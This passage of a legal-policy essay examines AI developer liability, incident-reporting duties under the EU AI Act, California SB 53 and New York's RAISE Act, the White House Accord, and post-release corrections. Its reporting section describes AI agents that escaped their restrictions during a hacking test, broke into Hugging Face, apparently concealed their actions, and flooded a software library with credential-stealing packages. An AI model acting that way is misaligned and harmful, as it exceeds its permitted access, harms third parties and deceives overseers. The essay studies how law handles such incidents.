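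A developer's own framework can hurt its defense more than an industry standard can, because it shows that the developer thought a precaution was possible and worth taking. If the developer promised a test in its framework and staff skipped it to meet a launch date, a jury would want to know why. American courts generally let juries consider a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care, but do not treat them as the legal standard.

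The usual objection is that this punishes candour. A developer that promises ten tests and runs nine may look worse in court than one that promises five and runs them all, although it has been more careful. Its lawyers would advise it to promise less, or to write so vaguely that nobody could prove a breach. Kierans and colleagues think thorough records instead reduce a responsible developer's liability, and they cite research on nuclear operators that involved judges, lawyers and insurers. But a regulator decides much of what a nuclear operator must record, whereas an AI developer can often choose what to record, so it has more opportunity to leave out whatever might embarrass it.

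The objection is a good reason for the law to set minimum tests, so that a developer gains nothing by promising fewer, but it does not justify keeping frameworks out of court, since they may be the best evidence of what the company thought before anyone was hurt. In US federal courts, plaintiffs already cannot use repairs made after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent or its product defective. If a developer adds a filter after a massacre, for example, plaintiffs cannot use the filter to prove that it should have had one before. California's courts do not extend this protection to strict product liability claims.

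### The duties in Europe, California and New York

Three sets of rules now impose some of these duties. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Article 55 of the AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operated in the state |
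| Testing | Must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and reduce systemic risks | Must publish and follow a framework, and summarise risk assessments when releasing a model | Much the same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
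| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Status | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European threshold of 10^25 calculations used to train a model is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models. The penalties differ much more. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. SB 53's maximum penalty was originally $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

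Only the European law directly requires developers to test their models. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which generally expects outside evaluators to take part but allows exceptions. *California SB 53* (2025) instead requires a large developer to describe how it sets thresholds and assesses risks, and then to do what it has described. The developer must disclose how much outsiders were involved in its assessments, but it doesn't have to involve any. However, it can incur a penalty for breaking its own framework even if nobody is hurt.

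SB 53 also makes it harder for executives to remain ignorant. A large developer must let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously, and must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share a report with an officer accused in it. If a report clearly described a crime that subordinates were planning, sharing it could give executives the knowledge that Article 28(b) of the Rome Statute requires.

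But the law would not have required the developer to test for the militia's lists. SB 53 covers only a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The militia's model did none of these things, because it followed an officer's instructions. The definition would therefore exclude the massacre even if the fighters killed 500 people. European law has a broader reporting rule, under which a "serious incident" includes one that indirectly leads to a death. But the code's main list of risks to test for also concentrates on weapons of mass destruction,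 hacking, loss of control and large-scale manipulation.

New York's law resembles California's, but its deadline is shorter and may start sooner. Under the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after it decides that one has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. California allows 15 days after the developer discovers the incident. New York's wording is close to the tribunals' "reason to know", because a developer cannot delay the deadline by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion. The duty still depends on the facts the developer has learned, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report them.

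New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can make further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The attorney general enforces the law, which gives victims no right to sue, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Under California's SB 53, too, only the attorney general can collect penalties. Victims in either state would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law and could try to use the developer's published framework as evidence.

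### Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of these reporting duties, and the American ones worked poorly. Arnold and Llerena concluded on the website Lawfare in July 2026 that state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. California, New York and Illinois share the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four categories. Three of them require actual harm, such as an injury or a billion dollars of damage, and the break-in had apparently caused none.

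The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought each condition uncertain. The agents had escaped their restrictions, but perhaps without hiding what they were doing. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, not inviting them to attack a real company. The last condition was the hardest to meet, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt. (Later investigations found more evidence of concealment, which strengthens the case on the first condition but does not settle the last.)

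Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is meant to start an investigation, but a developer may be unable to tell whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it. They also warn that a company that has to report only what its own risk assessments find has a reason to do fewer of them if the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments.

OpenAI reported the break-in to the European Union's AI Office, but in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the AI Act clearly required this. The Act's list of serious incidents includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines and the code of practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court. It is also uncertain whether the Act covers a model that a developer uses only internally, as OpenAI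 did with the main model in the attack. The institute notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

California may soon change its definition. An executive order directs state officials to recommend a definition that covers incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI wants developers to report observable events, such as a cyberattack by a model acting on its own, whether or not they cause harm. The institute would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Otherwise, developers could avoid reporting by failing to look, and a broader definition would mainly burden those who look hardest.

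### The White House Accord

The American federal government has relied mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The accord describes four layers of protection, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies are to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that these controls work, and have an outside auditor assess them. An independent board committee is to receive reports from everyone doing this work and make sure the company fixes any problems.

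The accord had no dates until 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone having audited a model.

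The accord imposes no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. It could still affect what courts expect of developers. If six of the largest AI companies hire auditors, a seventh that refuses will find it harder to argue that its practice is reasonable. The fourth layer may matter most for individuals, because directors who had read an auditor's warning could not later claim they were unaware of the problem. This exposure might also tempt companies to hire an undemanding auditor.

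A separate executive order in June told agencies to create a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to advanced models before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The scheme would exclude models that anyone can download, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*. If the aim is to find dangers while the developer can still act on them, these models most need testing before release, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

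### Correcting a hosted model

Suppose the developer discovers after release that armed groups are using its hosted model to find victims. Under the majority's approach in Bemba's case, an executive could choose the least disruptive measure he could reasonably expect to work. The mildest option would be to patch the model's safeguards, for example with a filter that blocks requests to match ethnicity with home addresses. The developer can add a filter quickly and for all users at once, but some may find a wording that gets past it.

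Retraining the model to refuse such requests may work better but takes longer. The developer also has to repeat its tests, because training can unintentionally change other behaviour. If retraining fails, the developer could restrict a feature, perhaps by letting only customers with verified identities upload large files of personal data. This would inconvenience many lawful users but would not depend on the model detecting a murderer's purpose.

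Withdrawing the model is the most severe measure. Every deployer would have to switch to another model or shut down its product, and a hospital might have no replacement ready. But an executive could not easily claim that withdrawal was impossible, because Lawfare reports that the Trump administration's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from the public in June 2026. Withdrawal would be easiest to justify if the model could reliably guide beginners through making a pathogen and no filter could stop it.

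Sometimes the developer should begin with a severe measure. If it needs a week to build a filter and expects killings within days, it should suspend the feature until the filter is ready. Suspending the whole model for two days might also harm users less than a permanent restriction that makes the model worse at ordinary work.

The developer may also have to warn people, whichever of these measures it takes. Deployers can search their records for customers who misused the model, but only if the developer tells them what to look for. The people on the militia's lists are harder to warn, since contacting them could reveal where they are. But the developer may be the only organisation outside the militia that knows they are in danger. Whatever product liability law requires by way of warnings after a sale, alerting peacekeepers would take little effort.

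### After the weights are public

If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't change the copy on the militia officer's laptop, but it can stop offering the weights for download and ask other websites to remove their copies. It can publish a safer version and tell the deployers it knows about to switch. It can also describe the danger so that others can prepare, although criminals will read the description too.

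The developer therefore has to meet almost all of its duty when it decides whether to release an open-weight model, and the tests before that decision must be stricter. The developer should test how dangerous a capable criminal could make the model, not only whether it refuses dangerous requests, because someone may train the refusals away. OpenAI did something like this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk.

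The law already covers some of these decisions. SB 53 counts making a model available for copying or modification as deploying it, so a developer that publishes the weights must also publish its risk assessments. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its duties unless they pose systemic risk.

Under SB 53, a developer cannot dismiss the risk from information its model reveals just because a competitor's published model reveals the same. The law excludes a risk from information that people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere, but only if the source is not another foundation model, its term for a general-purpose model. This rule is less helpful for proving causation, because a second copy of the same instructions may make no difference to a victim.

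Kierans and colleagues propose a broader form of responsibility. They point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if they failed to provide adequate security, and suggest that AI companies should likewise be responsible for misuse of their models. The comparison fits a developer that carelessly lets somebody steal its weights. It is weaker when a developer publishes the weights, because researchers and small businesses have many good uses for a free model, whereas the public has no good use for reactor fuel. A strict rule would deprive researchers and businesses of models they can study and run privately.

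Some of the duty remains after release. A developer that learns of a serious danger should at least stop distributing the version that has it, and apply what it has learned before releasing the next one. It could also host a model for several months before publishing the weights, to see how people misuse the model while corrections are still possible. Few criminals would reveal everything they might do in that time, but a trial period run in good faith would reveal some dangers that testers had not imagined.

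### Whether compliance should be a defence

Victims could still sue a developer that had met every requirement of SB 53. Under section 5(c), the law's duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies, so compliance is not a defence in itself. The developer could still offer it as evidence that it took reasonable care. American courts generally take a similar approach when a product meets a safety regulation, because they treat the regulation as a minimum.

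Developers can reasonably complain that a jury sees the one user who killed someone and not the millions whom a stricter model would have frustrated. Different juries may also demand different safeguards, so no developer can know in advance what is enough. A defence would give developers a clear target and a strong reason to meet it. Kierans and colleagues suggest that the government could certify developers' safety practices and encourage them to take part by capping their liability, as America has capped liability for nuclear accidents since 1957. But with a cap, victims of a large enough disaster would not receive full compensation.

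The Supreme Court has accepted something like a compliance defence when a regulator examines a product closely. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it barred most state-law claims over medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration had approved after a detailed review. But California does not approve models before release. The developer writes its own framework, runs the tests and publishes the summary. If following the framework were a complete defence, a developer could best protect itself by writing one that demanded as little as possible.

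A year after *Riegel*, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a patient to sue over a drug label that the same agency had approved, partly because manufacturers know more about their drugs than the regulator does, especially as new risks appear after approval. AI developers probably have an even greater knowledge advantage over their regulators. SB 53 also covers only catastrophes, so complying with it is little evidence of whether a developer was careful about an ordinary murder or the militia's lists.

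The better rule for now is to treat compliance as evidence of care. Legislators could offer stronger protection if an independent body had tested the model for the particular danger and approved the safeguards. A developer should lose that protection if it withheld information from the testers. The Institute for Law & AI suggests a narrower protection from sanctions for developers that report incidents, as in aviation. This would encourage candour, and victims could still claim compensation if the protection covered only government penalties.

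A compliance defence is easier to justify in criminal cases, because it is unfair to punish a company for omitting a safeguard when the ones it was told to use were legally sufficient. A breach of the rules is also easier to punish. Slabe, who opposes strict criminal liability for serious harm, accepts strict liability for a company that releases a model without a required audit. Even in criminal cases, a defence based on tests before release should not cover what the company learns afterwards. Passing every required test would not excuse the developer if it failed to act on the reviewer's written warning that a militia was about to use the model to kill.
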